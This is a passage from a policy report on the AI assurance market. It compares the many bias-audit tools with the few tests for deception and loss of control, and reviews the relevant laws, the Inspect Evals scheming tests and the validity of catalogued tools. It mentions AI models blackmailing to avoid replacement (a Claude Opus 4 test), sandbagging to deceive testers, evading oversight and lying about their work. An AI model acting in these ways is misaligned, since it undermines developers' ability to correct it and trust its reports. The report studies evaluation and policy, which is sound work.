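The employer has to publish a summary of the audit, but the law sets no pass mark. An employer with a ratio of 0.6 can keep using the tool, though it may still lose a discrimination case. Each audit expires after a year, so auditors get repeat business. One of Holistic AI's five products in the OECD catalogue and at least one of the British case studies deal with this one city's law.

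Public procurement adds to the demand. British public authorities have a legal duty to consider equality in their decisions, including what they buy, so a council has good reason to ask the supplier of a benefits system for a bias test. The Alan Turing Institute's method for national security, one of the British case studies, also helps a government customer assess an outside supplier. A government could also use such contracts to require tests for deception.

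Assurance tools have many possible customers. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* counted 5,862 AI companies in Britain, 58% more than a year earlier, and that excludes most of the banks, councils and shops that only use AI. Even if only 1% of these companies commissioned a bias audit, there would be 59 customers, about four times the upper end of the 5 to 15 companies that the EU Code's safety chapter was meant to cover.

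The British portfolio suits this broad market. Visitors to the UK government's search page can filter case studies by 18 economic sectors, from farming to the arts, and by ten business functions, including human resources and marketing. For example, a bank's personnel department can find bias audits by selecting three filters.

### What British assurance firms earn and sell

The UK government's market study estimated that 524 firms supply AI assurance goods and services in Britain, 84 of them specialists. *What is AI assurance*, from BCS, the British professional body for computing, reports that these firms employ about 12,572 people and produce about £1.01 billion in gross value added (the value of their output minus the goods and services used to make it). The specialists account for about £360 million of this, an average of £4.3 million each. The other 440 firms average about £1.5 million,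 so assurance may be a sideline for many of them.

Two forecasts for the UK's AI assurance market in 2035 differ by a factor of almost three. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* estimates £6.53 billion if the growth of the previous five years continues, equivalent to about 18.5% a year from 2024. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* forecasts more than £18.8 billion, or about 30% a year, if the country also overcomes the barriers to widespread AI adoption. The higher forecast therefore depends largely on ordinary businesses using more AI.

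It is harder to find out what the firms sell. *UK government outlines actions to facilitate AI assurance market growth*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, describes assurance as checking that AI systems work as intended, with a focus on fairness, transparency and privacy. That description fits the products in the catalogues, but the headline figures don't divide sales by risk, so we can't tell how much of the £1.01 billion comes from bias audits. The techniques in the British portfolio include data assurance, risk assessments and warranties, which a firm could sell for almost any risk.

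Frontier Economics also found that both supply and demand were below their potential, and identified four causes:

- information asymmetries, for example when a buyer can't tell a good audit from a bad one
- positive externalities, meaning that people other than the buyer benefit
- uncertainty about the AI market
- coordination failure

The second cause could help explain the gap between fairness and loss of control. A bias audit partly benefits job applicants, who don't pay for it. But applicants can sue, which gives the employer a financial reason to consider them. If a frontier model escaped control, the victims could be anywhere, and the damage could exceed what the developer could pay. A developer that considered only its own costs would therefore spend too little on prevention unless the law required more.

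The British government is trying to develop the assurance market, especially the part served by independent firms, which it considers relatively small. *One year on* (2026), an event page from the trade association techUK, lists four immediate actions in the government's September 2025 roadmap: a consortium to professionalise the industry, a skills framework, a study of what information assurers need from the companies they assess, and an innovation fund. techUK's *DSIT’s AI Assurance Roadmap takes its next step* adds that the AI Security Institute and the National Physical Laboratory are leading related work on measurement. This could bring the institute's expertise in testing for loss of control to firms that mostly serve other customers.

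### A handful of buyers for tests of loss of control

The main customers for loss-of-control tests are frontier developers and public bodies such as UK AISI. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that developers increasingly rely on outside evaluators to assess dangerous capabilities before a release. But these evaluators often have limited time, information and access to the model.

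A few customers can still spend a lot of money, since one evaluation of a frontier model may cost more than many bias audits. A public catalogue is useful when buyers and sellers don't know each other, and a listing can help a vendor's marketing. But an evaluator with fifteen possible customers can contact them all directly, so it has less reason to list its tool.

Public institutes can also use government money to develop tests that no customer has ordered, but they still have to decide whether and where to publish them. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute published with the EU Code's safety chapter, the chapter's chairs praised UK AISI for using unusually high government pay to recruit experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, even though it has no regulation to enforce. They wanted the European Commission's AI Safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

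### What recent laws require

Four recent sets of rules could increase demand for such tests. All four name loss of control, but only the EU Code specifically requires developers to evaluate their models for it.

| Rules | How they cover loss of control | What large developers must do | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | One of four risks that developers must always assess | Evaluate the model and reduce unacceptable risks | Outside evaluators, with exceptions; the Commission enforces the underlying law |
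| California's SB 53 | Part of the definitions of catastrophic risk and safety incident | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 15 days | No required audit |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 72 hours | No required audit |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Same as California | Publish and follow a framework from 2028; report incidents within 72 hours | Annual independent audit from 2028 |

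**The EU Code** is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act's binding rules for the most advanced general-purpose models. Developers who sign it must normally test the model themselves and have outside evaluators test it too. They can skip the outside testing if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and find no qualified evaluator.

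The second exception weakens demand where expertise is scarcest. If hardly anyone can test for loss of control, a developer can proceed without an outside evaluation, although it must account for the extra uncertainty. But the Code indirectly creates demand for work on deception, because developers must minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers, for example by deliberately doing badly. Someone who tests whether a model can help make a biological weapon therefore also has to consider deception.

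Bias is less prominent in the Code than in the catalogues. The Code lists discriminatory bias as a possible source of risk, and developers should consider non-discrimination and privacy when they look for further risks. But neither discrimination nor privacy is among the four risks they must always assess.

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can request documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* adds that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request for information. It can also commission independent evaluations, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power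 Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, which would make it a buyer of tests as well as a regulator.

**The three American laws** define catastrophic risk in nearly identical terms. California's has been in force since January 2026, and the other two take effect in January 2027. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from CSET's archive of AI laws, reproduces the Californian text. A risk is catastrophic if a frontier model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of behaviour by the model, including evading the control of its developer or user. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts this focus with more immediate concerns such as bias and privacy.

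A large developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must follow the framework and summarise the results of its assessments when it releases a model. None of the three laws specifies which tests to run, so a developer with a weak test for loss of control could comply if it described the test honestly and ran it.

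Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check compliance and would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions. The organisation campaigns for stricter rules, but the law's text supports its point about verification. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* doesn't require audits either, though it sets up an office to receive incident reports and makes large developers pay its running costs.

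The incident rules leave out much of what testers look for. Loss of control counts as an incident in its own right only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the purchasing agent that ignored its manager would not qualify. Deception counts if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but not during a test designed to provoke it. These rules therefore give developers more reason to monitor models in use than to build new deception tests.

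Illinois partly meets the objection about verification by requiring an annual audit, which has no equivalent in the other two states, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have relevant technical expertise, see unredacted documents and have no financial interest in the developer. The audit covers the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the rules on frameworks and transparency, but the auditor doesn't have to test the model. This should create work for people who write audit guides and record-keeping software, but perhaps very little for people who write tests.

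### How often federal documents mention each risk

If legislators and officials in Washington wrote mostly about discrimination, their attention might explain why there are so many fairness tools. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, counted how many of 684 federal AI documents from January 2020 to January 2026 cover each of 24 risks. The study, led from MIT, treats coverage as detailed if a document sets out explicit measures with clear procedures, usually in at least a paragraph. The totals in the main text match the counts in the appendix:

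| Risk | Brief coverage | Detailed coverage | Total | Share of 684 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System security | 259 | 73 | 332 | 49% |
| Privacy | 136 | 48 | 184 | 27% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 83 | 40 | 123 | 18% |
| Unfair discrimination | 50 | 37 | 87 | 13% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 52 | 32 | 84 | 12% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 28 | 10 | 38 | 6% |

Unfair discrimination appears in fewer documents than dangerous capabilities, which include deception, so federal attention alone can't explain why fairness is so common among the tools. Among documents that cover these risks in detail, the gap narrows to 40 versus 37.

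The ranking also depends on how the researchers defined their categories. They counted unequal performance, such as a face-recognition system that works worse for some groups, separately from discrimination, though many people would call both fairness problems. One or both appear in 87 to 171 documents, depending on the overlap, so fairness could rank above dangerous capabilities. But even 171 documents would be only 25% of the total, about half the figure for system security, whereas 40% of the tools in RAND's inventory addressed fairness.

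Federal attention fits better for AI pursuing its own goals, since only 10 documents (1.5%) cover that risk in detail. With so few documents, though, a few labelling errors would matter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified the documents after the classification team had compared several models with human reviewers on just six documents. The appendix also swaps the definitions of the fraud and weapons categories, but this doesn't affect the six rows above.

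A more important limitation is that the collection generally leaves out laws that don't specifically address AI, such as Title VII, which probably creates more demand for bias audits than all the bills that mention bias. It also excludes state and city laws, including New York City's hiring law and SB 53, and includes proposals that never became law. The study is evidence against the idea that federal AI policy made fairness tools common, but it doesn't test whether older discrimination law did.

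### What the demand explanation predicts

If demand determines what catalogues list, the new laws should first lead to procedural tools. Templates for frontier frameworks, incident-reporting checklists and guides to the Illinois audit should appear by the end of 2028, though perhaps only a few, because the laws cover few developers. The number of tests for loss of control should grow more slowly, and mainly in response to the EU Code.

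Tools for controlling ordinary companies' AI agents should increase in number faster than either, because many more organisations will use agents than will train frontier models. There are already signs of this, since seven of the twenty newest OECD entries in November 2026 dealt with agents or the tools they use. A bank might want a log of its agents' actions for the same reason it wants a bias audit, to have evidence if a customer complains.

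If the catalogues still lacked tests for loss of control in 2028, the reason could be that the tests have few buyers, that loss of control is hard to measure, or that tools from GitHub must meet a popularity cut-off. A comparison with tests for chemical and biological weapons would be more informative, because the same developers need both kinds of test and the same four sets of rules name both risks. If the catalogues added many tests for these weapons but hardly any for loss of control, the number of buyers could not explain the difference.

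The demand explanation would also be less plausible if the number of listed deception tests rose rapidly before many more organisations had a reason to buy them, or if new hiring-bias tools kept appearing at a steady rate in places that had repealed their audit laws. General discrimination law might still sustain some demand for hiring-bias tools in those places.

Demand explains which tools people package and list better than it explains which tests they create. Li and colleagues found as many agent benchmarks on autonomy and control as on privacy, even though the former have few customers. Researchers evidently write tests for reasons other than sales, such as curiosity, grants or concern about the risk.

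## Where tests for deception and loss of control are published

Researchers mostly publish tests for deception and loss of control where other researchers will look, such as GitHub, papers and specialised collections. A test can therefore be free to download but missing from a government catalogue. MASK, for example, pressures a model to lie and checks whether it contradicts its own beliefs. Anyone can get it from Inspect Evals, a collection of tests for language models that UK AISI created with Arcadia Impact, a British non-profit, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre.

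### How a test gets into Inspect Evals

The tests run on Inspect, the UK AISI software that has two entries in the OECD catalogue. An evaluation written for Inspect needs a dataset of tasks and a scorer that grades the results. To test whether a coding assistant lies about its work, as in the earlier example, a developer could write a set of bugs to fix, let the model work on them in a sandbox, and have the scorer compare the model's final report with the log. Inspect sends the tasks to the model and records what happens, so other people can repeat the test on a different company's model.

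A shared format also makes it easier for an institute to use tests developed elsewhere. UK AISI's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* requires contributors to build their evaluations in Inspect and follow a common template.

Inspect Evals used to host the code for every test and check its quality before accepting it. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains why this stopped working once the collection had more than 120 evaluations. Tests needed different versions of the same software, and thorough checks made submitting a test slow. Since 8 May 2026, new tests have stayed in their developers' own repositories, and the collection has only pointed to them. The process now has five steps:

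1. The developer writes the test for Inspect and puts it in a public GitHub repository.
2. The developer or someone else fills in a short file with a title, a description and the exact version of the code.
3. A program checks that the repository is public, that this version exists and that the test's name is not already taken.
4. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, checks that the test looks runnable, that the description is accurate and that the code does nothing malicious.
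5. A reviewer notifies the people who maintain the test before adding it.

This check is stricter than the one the OECD describes for its catalogue, because Claude compares the description with the code. There is also no popularity cut-off, so the invented deception test with 40 stars could get in. But a test can pass the checks without measuring what it is supposed to measure. Inspect Evals used to require tests to meet its guidelines on validity and scoring, but these are now optional. The maintainers plan to show users how well each test follows them.

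The security check could flag some tests of loss of control. It looks for code that steals passwords or runs arbitrary commands, and a realistic test for self-replication might contain code that looks similar. A maintainer can override the check if the code is harmless.

### What the collection contains

In June 2026, UK AISI's *Evals*, an index on the Inspect website, listed 222 entries. We counted 129 from Inspect Evals and 93 from Inspect Harbor, a Meridian Labs collection of mostly coding tests. In the table, we count each entry under its heading in the index.

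| Category | Entries |
|---|---|
| Coding | 72 |
| Reasoning | 30 |
| Safeguards | 21 |
| Science | 20 |
| Knowledge | 17 |
| Assistants | 14 |
| Cybersecurity | 14 |
| Professional | 11 |
| Mathematics | 9 |
| Multimodal | 7 |
| Scheming | 6 |
| Law | 1 |

Scheming means that an AI system secretly pursues aims its developers or users don't share. The six entries in this category make up only 3% of the index and 5% of the tests from Inspect Evals. That collection consists mostly of tests of ordinary skills, even though a safety institute founded it. The index has even fewer tests for bias. It lists two, BBQ and BOLD, under knowledge and one, StereoSet, under safeguards.

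Four of the six scheming entries test what a model can do. Three of these, from Google DeepMind, test whether a model can reason about its surroundings, get around oversight, and complete tasks that would help it spread, such as installing a model on another computer. The fourth, SAD, tests what a model knows about itself and its situation. The other two entries are closer to tests of what a model tends to do. Agentic Misalignment puts a model in a fictional company that plans to replace it, and InstrumentalEval checks a model's answers for power-seeking, self-preservation and strategic deception.

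As in the OECD catalogue, the category labels make some relevant tests hard to find. MASK, the most direct test of lying in the index, is listed under safeguards. AI autonomy has no category, but at least four of the coding entries test whether an agent can do machine-learning research. In one of them, PaperBench, agents have to replicate 20 research papers from scratch. The benchmarks that Prandi and colleagues studied had no questions on automating AI research.

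The labels have also changed. UK AISI's *Inspect Evals*, which seems to be an older list, has a bias category with two tests, BBQ and BOLD. The June index has no bias category and puts both tests under knowledge, so counting by label would miss them. Both lists have the same six scheming tests, but the number of cybersecurity tests grew from 10 to 14.

Bias looks much more prominent if we count samples (individual test cases) instead of entries. The index lists 69,991 samples for the three bias tests and 889 for the six scheming tests, or about 79 to 1. This comparison understates the scheming tests, because the index often counts samples from only one part of a test. For example, the Google DeepMind test on spreading has ten tasks but is listed as one sample. A single task can also take an agent many steps, whereas a BBQ sample is one multiple-choice question.

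The Inspect index has more entries for deception than for fairness, whereas the OECD's twenty newest entries had three dedicated fairness tests and none for deception. But this difference is weak evidence about fairness work in general, since Inspect is for language models and most of the older bias toolkits are for models that make hiring or lending decisions. Security is even harder to compare, because most of the cybersecurity tests in the Inspect index measure whether a model could attack or defend other systems, while the OECD's security tools mainly protect AI systems from attackers.

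### A dashboard for the EU Code

The public dashboard for the EU Code's four main risks, which dates from September 2026, also runs on Inspect. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* describes how it selects 1,188 items from its 19 benchmarks and tests 18 models on them. The paper doesn't give the number of items for each risk, but the dashboard shows which benchmarks it uses:

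| Risk | Benchmarks shown | Counted in the grade | Responses graded by two AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 11 | 11 | 6,605 |
| Offensive cyber operations | 5 | 3 | 3,000 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 3 | 2 | 1,884 |
| Loss of control | 1 | 1 | 550 |

The dashboard shows 20 benchmarks rather than 19, perhaps because two of them come from the same source. The last column isn't a count of items, because one item can produce many responses and some responses don't need an AI grader. If every benchmark had supplied the same number of items, loss of control would have about 63 items, or 5% of the total.

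The whole grade for loss of control therefore depends on one benchmark, a multiple-choice questionnaire about whether a model wants power, resources or survival, and whether it would side with other AI systems against the people running it. The Mythos 5 investigation showed that a model's answers can be a poor guide to its actions. The dashboard also makes each question more realistic by placing it in a simulated workplace with documents and a conversation history, but the model still only has to answer it.

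The researchers only lightly checked how well their method works for loss of control. People agreed perfectly with each other and with the AI graders, but on at most five responses. In a separate check, a person judged that 23 of 24 rewritten loss-of-control items still tested the original harm, compared with 16 of 24 for manipulation.

Users can also choose how much a model's capability affects its grade. If *s* is the safety score, *c* is the capability score and *w* is the weight on capability, all but the last on a scale of 0 to 100, then:

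grade = *s*^(1 − *w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

With *w* = 0, the grade depends only on the model's behaviour in the tests. With *w* = 0.5, a model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 60 gets √(80 × 40), or about 57. A more capable model with the same safety score would get a lower grade. The formula combines capability and propensity and is easy to adjust, but the capability score comes from a general index of intelligence, which doesn't directly measure whether a model could escape control.

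Readers may still read too much into the grades. In a survey of 21 users, 20 said they understood what a score represents, but only 10 said they understood what it does not represent. The researchers warn that the dashboard covers the four risks unevenly and can't certify a model as safe or compliant. The code and data are public, so someone else could add one of the scheming tests from Inspect Evals.

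### Auditing tools, joint tests and system cards

Some newer tools generate tests instead of supplying a fixed list. Anthropic released one of them, Petri, as open-source software in October 2025. The tester describes a situation in ordinary language, and an AI model plays the users and software that the tested model interacts with. Another model reads the transcript and scores it for behaviours such as deception and power-seeking. Bloom, which Anthropic released two months later, starts from a description of a behaviour and writes the situations itself.

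Evaluators also publish such software. UK AISI's ControlArena is an open-source library for experiments on controlling AI agents that may not be trustworthy. People still have to check the automated grades for false alarms, as they do in UK AISI's sabotage tests.

Governments have shared methods through an international network of AI institutes, but its joint tests have concentrated on more familiar risks than deception and loss of control. The third joint exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents, with one part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on cybersecurity. Its main aim was to improve testing methods, and many of the lessons, such as how to grade an agent's actions in several languages, could also help with tests for deception.

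Developers publish many of their own results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. A system card can contain the most detailed public evidence about deception in a new model, but it often describes a test without providing the code. Developers sometimes publish the code later. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, described a test set in a fictional company, in which the model resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. The next month, Anthropic published a study of similar situations with models from several developers, along with the code. The resulting test, Agentic Misalignment, now has a version in Inspect Evals.

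### What has reached the OECD catalogue

The OECD catalogue lists Inspect, but its descriptions don't mention the collection of scheming tests that can be run on it. A visitor would have to find those on Inspect's own website. Inspect Evals, Petri, Bloom and ControlArena were not among the twenty newest entries in either August or November 2026, and the EU Code dashboard was not among those in November. They could be among the older entries, but a visitor who didn't know their names would have trouble finding them.

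The people who run these collections know about the catalogue. In February 2026, UK AISI, the OECD, Mozilla and others held a session on open-source tools at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. They invited developers to submit by 31 March tools that assess, measure or monitor AI safety, security and trustworthiness, which would have included tests for deception. The OECD promised to feature a selection in its catalogue.

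Another possible source of entries is the Hiroshima Process, under which the G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023. The OECD collects reports from companies on how they follow the code. At least nine entries appeared in the catalogue on 3 and 4 June 2026, including tools from Amazon and Salesforce, which had both pledged to report under the process. On 2 June, at an event described in *Advancing International Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the OECD presented a new version of the reporting framework and planned to discuss how the framework could help companies share tools and metrics.

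The timing makes a connection plausible, and a connection would explain why Amazon's entry for Nova Premier describes how the company assessed a model instead of offering a tool. But the OECD doesn't give a source for the entries. The open call might account for some of them, such as SegMate, an open-source toolkit from the Vector Institute. It is less likely to account for Fuel iX, a platform for businesses whose entry doesn't describe it as open source. Settling the question would require matching the entries to the companies' reports or asking the OECD.

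If the batch did come from the reports, the reports would be a promising way to get tests for loss of control into the catalogue, because frontier developers are among the companies that report. This doesn't seem to have happened yet. The June entries on the catalogue's front page include tools for fairness, energy use and customer service, but no test for deception.

### India's Trusted AI Commons

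India has proposed an international collection called the Trusted AI Commons, but there is little sign that anyone can use it yet. The idea was still under discussion in late 2025, when CeRAI, a research centre at IIT Madras, used its event page *IndiaAI Impact Summit 2026* to invite experts to explore the need for a shared repository of safety tools and benchmarks. At the summit in February 2026, governments recognised the "development" of the Commons in a declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). The declaration describes it as a voluntary, non-binding platform for technical resources, tools, benchmarks and best practices.

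IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the official page of summit results, includes a framework for the Commons but no list of tools. The OECD invited submissions partly to help shape the Commons, which it still called "upcoming" at the time.

CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from an Indian policy research centre, describes plans for a federated repository, in which different organisations would keep their own parts. India would host a small secretariat, and a steering group would meet twice a year. By February, UNICEF and 22 countries, including Britain but not the United States, had endorsed the framework.

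According to CPPR, the Commons would contain evaluation tools, benchmarks, auditing instruments, red-teaming frameworks and methods for reducing bias. Bias is the only specific risk on that list. Tests for deception could go under several of the other headings, but the Commons could end up with the same labelling problem as the existing catalogues.

The Trusted AI Commons is also easy to confuse with the Global AI Impact Commons, another outcome of the summit, which is for successful uses of AI. *What India's Push for Global Digital Repositories Tells Us* (Basu, 2026) quotes the head of the IndiaAI Mission describing an "AI commons" of use cases just before the summit. A growing collection of use cases would not mean that more safety tests were available.

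### Why some tests stay private

Some tests need access that the public doesn't have. An evaluator may need to test a model before its release, switch off some of its safeguards or read its full reasoning. The need for such access is a better reason to keep results private than to keep the test private. UK AISI could publish the code for a test, run it on an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement and let others run it once the model is available.

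Publishing a test can also spoil it, because developers train models on text from the internet, which may then include the test. A model could memorise the answers to a test of knowledge. A test of deception has no answers to memorise, but the model may learn to recognise the situation and behave well, which makes the test useless.

Rewording a test offers some protection against memorisation, so the EU Code dashboard leaves scores on the original items out of its grades and uses reworded items and new situations instead. Rewording changed the average score by less than 3.5 points for all 18 models. The models may not have memorised much, or they may still have recognised the reworded items. The new situations had a larger effect, lowering one model's score by more than 20 points, but they also changed the task, so the drop doesn't prove memorisation.

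An evaluator can get better evidence by keeping part of a test secret. Suppose an institute writes 500 similar situations, publishes 100 at random and keeps the other 400 secret. If a later model deceives the user in 2 of the published situations (2%) and 40 of the secret ones (10%), it has probably learned something about the published ones. The institute can then use the 10% figure, and everyone else can still see from the published situations what kind of test it was.

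A third reason is the risk of misuse. A realistic test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may contain information that would help a person build one. Developers of public tests sometimes avoid this by measuring something less dangerous. WMDP, for example, uses multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Tests of loss of control raise a similar problem if they describe in detail how an AI system could evade monitoring, because attackers and future models could learn from them.

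Only some tests for alignment problems would be much help to an attacker if published. A test of whether an assistant lies about its work would be little help. It may still become less useful over time once it is public, but the developer could list its name, purpose and method in a catalogue and give the full version only to evaluators. The link on the OECD's submission form could lead to a page about the test instead of the test itself.

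Outsiders can't check whether a secret test is any good. A developer could report that its model passed a secret test for deception even though the test was too easy or the model recognised it. An independent evaluator with access to the full test and the model can reduce this problem.

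## Whether listed tools work and are used

Outsiders can check a public tool more easily than a secret one, but most tools come without evidence that anyone has checked them. There is even less evidence on how many organisations use them. A long list of bias tools therefore doesn't show that developers have bias under control.

### How often anyone checks a tool

*The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 226 tools from the research literature and found some evidence of validation for 82 (36%). The bar for validation was low, since hypothetical case studies counted as well as pilots in real organisations, and a tool's creators could do the checking themselves. The other 144 may include good tools, since some developers consulted experts or users during development and may have seen no need for a separate check.

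Of the validated tools, 78% address the work of developers, and only 10% address the people affected by an AI system, such as a rejected job applicant who suspects bias.

Gunashekar and colleagues also found limited evidence that British and American tools had been formally assessed, and recommended making assessment part of developing and using them. The full study, published by RAND (2024), adds that nobody seemed to have systematically compared groups of similar tools to learn what works. It cites two interviews for each of these findings, so they are closer to expert impressions than to a count.

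### Questionable methods in government tools

Governments also recommend methods that researchers have criticised. In *Risky Analysis*, a review for the non-profit World Privacy Forum, Kaye and Dixon (2023) examined 18 AI governance tools from governments and multilateral bodies. Seven mentioned, recommended or included at least one of three such methods: the American four-fifths rule, and SHAP and LIME, which are ways of explaining a model's decisions.

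| Governance tool | What the review objected to |
|---|---|
| Chile's terms for buying AI | Mentions LIME as a possible explanation method |
| Inter-American Development Bank's data science handbook | Has a workbook section on the idea behind SHAP |
| India's approach to responsible AI | Mentions SHAP and LIME |
| Monetary Authority of Singapore's fairness method | Refers to the four-fifths rule and two bias toolkits that use it |
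| Singapore's AI Verify | Runs SHAP in its software |
| US Government Accountability Office's framework | Names AI Fairness 360 as an example of guidance |
| OECD catalogue | Has 15 entries based on the criticised methods |

In *How To Assess AI Governance Tools*, Kaye told Hendrix (2024) that 38% of the tools included "faulty AI fixes". That claim is too strong because the count includes passing mentions. For example, the review's objection to AI Fairness 360 concerns only one of its many algorithms. A related document from the Monetary Authority of Singapore even warns that SHAP and LIME may introduce bias.

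Kaye also praised the Chilean terms because, under them, public bodies are supposed to decide how to measure fairness instead of leaving the choice to the vendor. The 39% is best understood as the share of tools worth a closer look.

The four-fifths rule doesn't determine whether a difference between groups is lawful, even for hiring in the United States, where a smaller difference can be unlawful and a larger one lawful. In June 2023, the chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission described the rule as only "a check". Programmers have nevertheless built its 80% threshold into software that people use in other countries and for other kinds of decision.

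An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a welfare agency's model clears 99% of claims from one group and 98% from another, and sends the rest to fraud investigators. The ratio is:

0.98 / 0.99 ≈ 0.99

This is far above 0.8, so the model passes. But people in the second group are twice as likely to face an investigation, at 2% compared with 1%.

Bias tools can also miss a problem by checking one characteristic at a time, which researchers call "fairness gerrymandering". Suppose an employer receives 100 applications from each of four groups and selects these numbers:

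| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 70 | 30 | 100 of 200 |
| White applicants | 30 | 70 | 100 of 200 |
| All applicants | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

The employer selects Black women at less than half the rate of Black men. A tool that checks race and sex separately misses this difference because the selection rate is 50% for each race and each sex.

SHAP uses a method from game theory to divide credit for a single prediction among a model's inputs, but the result depends on which inputs the analyst includes. LIME fits a simple model to random cases similar to the one in question, so a second run can draw a different sample and give a different explanation. For a rejected loan, either method might rank income as the most important input. Both can mislead when the underlying model is complex. In one survey, many data scientists who used SHAP-based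 tools couldn't accurately describe what the scores meant.

The 15 entries were about 2% of the roughly 800 tools and metrics in the OECD catalogue at the end of 2023. Kaye and Dixon looked for only three methods, so their review doesn't show that the other 98% are sound. Nine of the 15 are versions of one idea, the game-theory method behind SHAP, and SHAP and LIME each seem to appear twice.

### The OECD's reply

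The OECD agreed with the concerns. *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools* reports that Karine Perset, an OECD representative, told Andrews the organization could not vet every tool but was working on a way for people to report problems with an entry. Dixon, who Andrews says helped create the catalogue, told VentureBeat that the OECD was willing to work with the World Privacy Forum on improvements.

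A reporting system would help with flaws that users notice, but less with a threshold hidden in the code of a bias toolkit, because users can't report a threshold they don't know about. Kaye and Dixon found that even careful researchers could overlook such problems.

### Why a good measurement may change nothing

An auditor needs more than a valid test. Ojewale and colleagues sorted their 390 audit tools into seven stages of an audit, and a tool could belong to more than one stage. The counts below come from the paper's discussion of each stage, and its summary table gives slightly higher figures for most stages.

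| Stage | Tools | Example of what the tools do |
|---|---|---|
| Discovering harms | 43 | Collect reports of incidents |
| Setting standards | 184 | Provide principles and checklists |
| Getting access through the company | 12 | Let auditors query a model |
| Collecting data independently | 42 | Gather data from volunteers |
| Analysing performance | 116 | Measure accuracy or fairness |
| Communicating results | 2 | Display data for a wider audience |
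| Advocacy | 13 | Help affected people organise |

Only 27 of the performance tools, or 7% of the whole collection, evaluate fairness. Other tools, such as Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist, address fairness without measuring it. Counting every tool labelled "fairness" can therefore overstate the number of fairness tests.

The 35 interviewees, who build audit tools or carry out audits, worked at 24 organisations, including technology companies, government agencies, universities and newsrooms. The researchers found most of them through their own contacts, so the interviews are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

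Lack of access to data was one of the problems interviewees mentioned most. An outside auditor can't use a fairness test without data, and the company being audited often decides who gets it. Auditors who collect their own data risk retaliation. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with data from volunteers. Some interviewees also feared prosecution under an American computer-crime law.

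Others doubted the methods. The most popular performance tool that Ojewale and colleagues found on GitHub was SHAP, one of the methods Kaye and Dixon criticise. Many auditors adapted existing tools or wrote their own.

Few tools help an auditor get a company to act on the results, and the law may not help either, since New York City's audit law sets no pass mark. In an earlier survey that Ojewale and colleagues cite, over 65% of audit practitioners said they needed, but didn't have, a commitment from the audited organisation to fix problems by a set time. Tests for deception have the same limitation, since detecting deception doesn't protect anyone if the developer releases the model unchanged.

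### How many organisations use the tools

Some listed tools have users. RAND classified 111 of its 233 tools (48%) as implemented in multiple projects. But RAND relied largely on existing descriptions of the tools, and "multiple projects" could mean two projects at the company that built the tool. Ojewale and colleagues cite a survey of 152 audit practitioners, in which 62% used existing tools such as AI Fairness 360 but only 7% followed a standard framework for the whole audit.

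Use outside the auditing profession may be much lower. RAi UK's *Frameworks and Toolkits for Assuring Responsible AI* (2025), from a British research programme, reports little evidence that organisations widely use any of the tools in the OECD catalogue. This doesn't prove that use is low, because there may simply be no good data. But people from government, public services and industry who attended the programme's workshop in April 2025 gave several reasons why an organisation might not adopt a toolkit:

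- No law clearly requires it.
- Many toolkits seem to do the same thing, and it is hard to choose between them.
- New rules or technology may soon make it out of date.
- There is little evidence that the benefits justify the cost, especially for small firms.

Developers also tend to build toolkits without much input from their intended users. Even those who consult users may struggle to keep a toolkit current. One team that RAi UK funded wrote a guide to transparency rules for small businesses, but lacked the staff to keep updating it as the rules changed.

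Most of these obstacles should matter less for a bias audit that the law requires, as in New York City. But an employer that only wants to comply may treat the audit as a formality, which RAi UK calls "checkbox compliance".

### What an imperfect tool can still do

A flawed test can expose a real problem. Suppose 30 of 100 hiring models are biased, and a test flags 18 of the biased models and 7 of the 70 fair ones.

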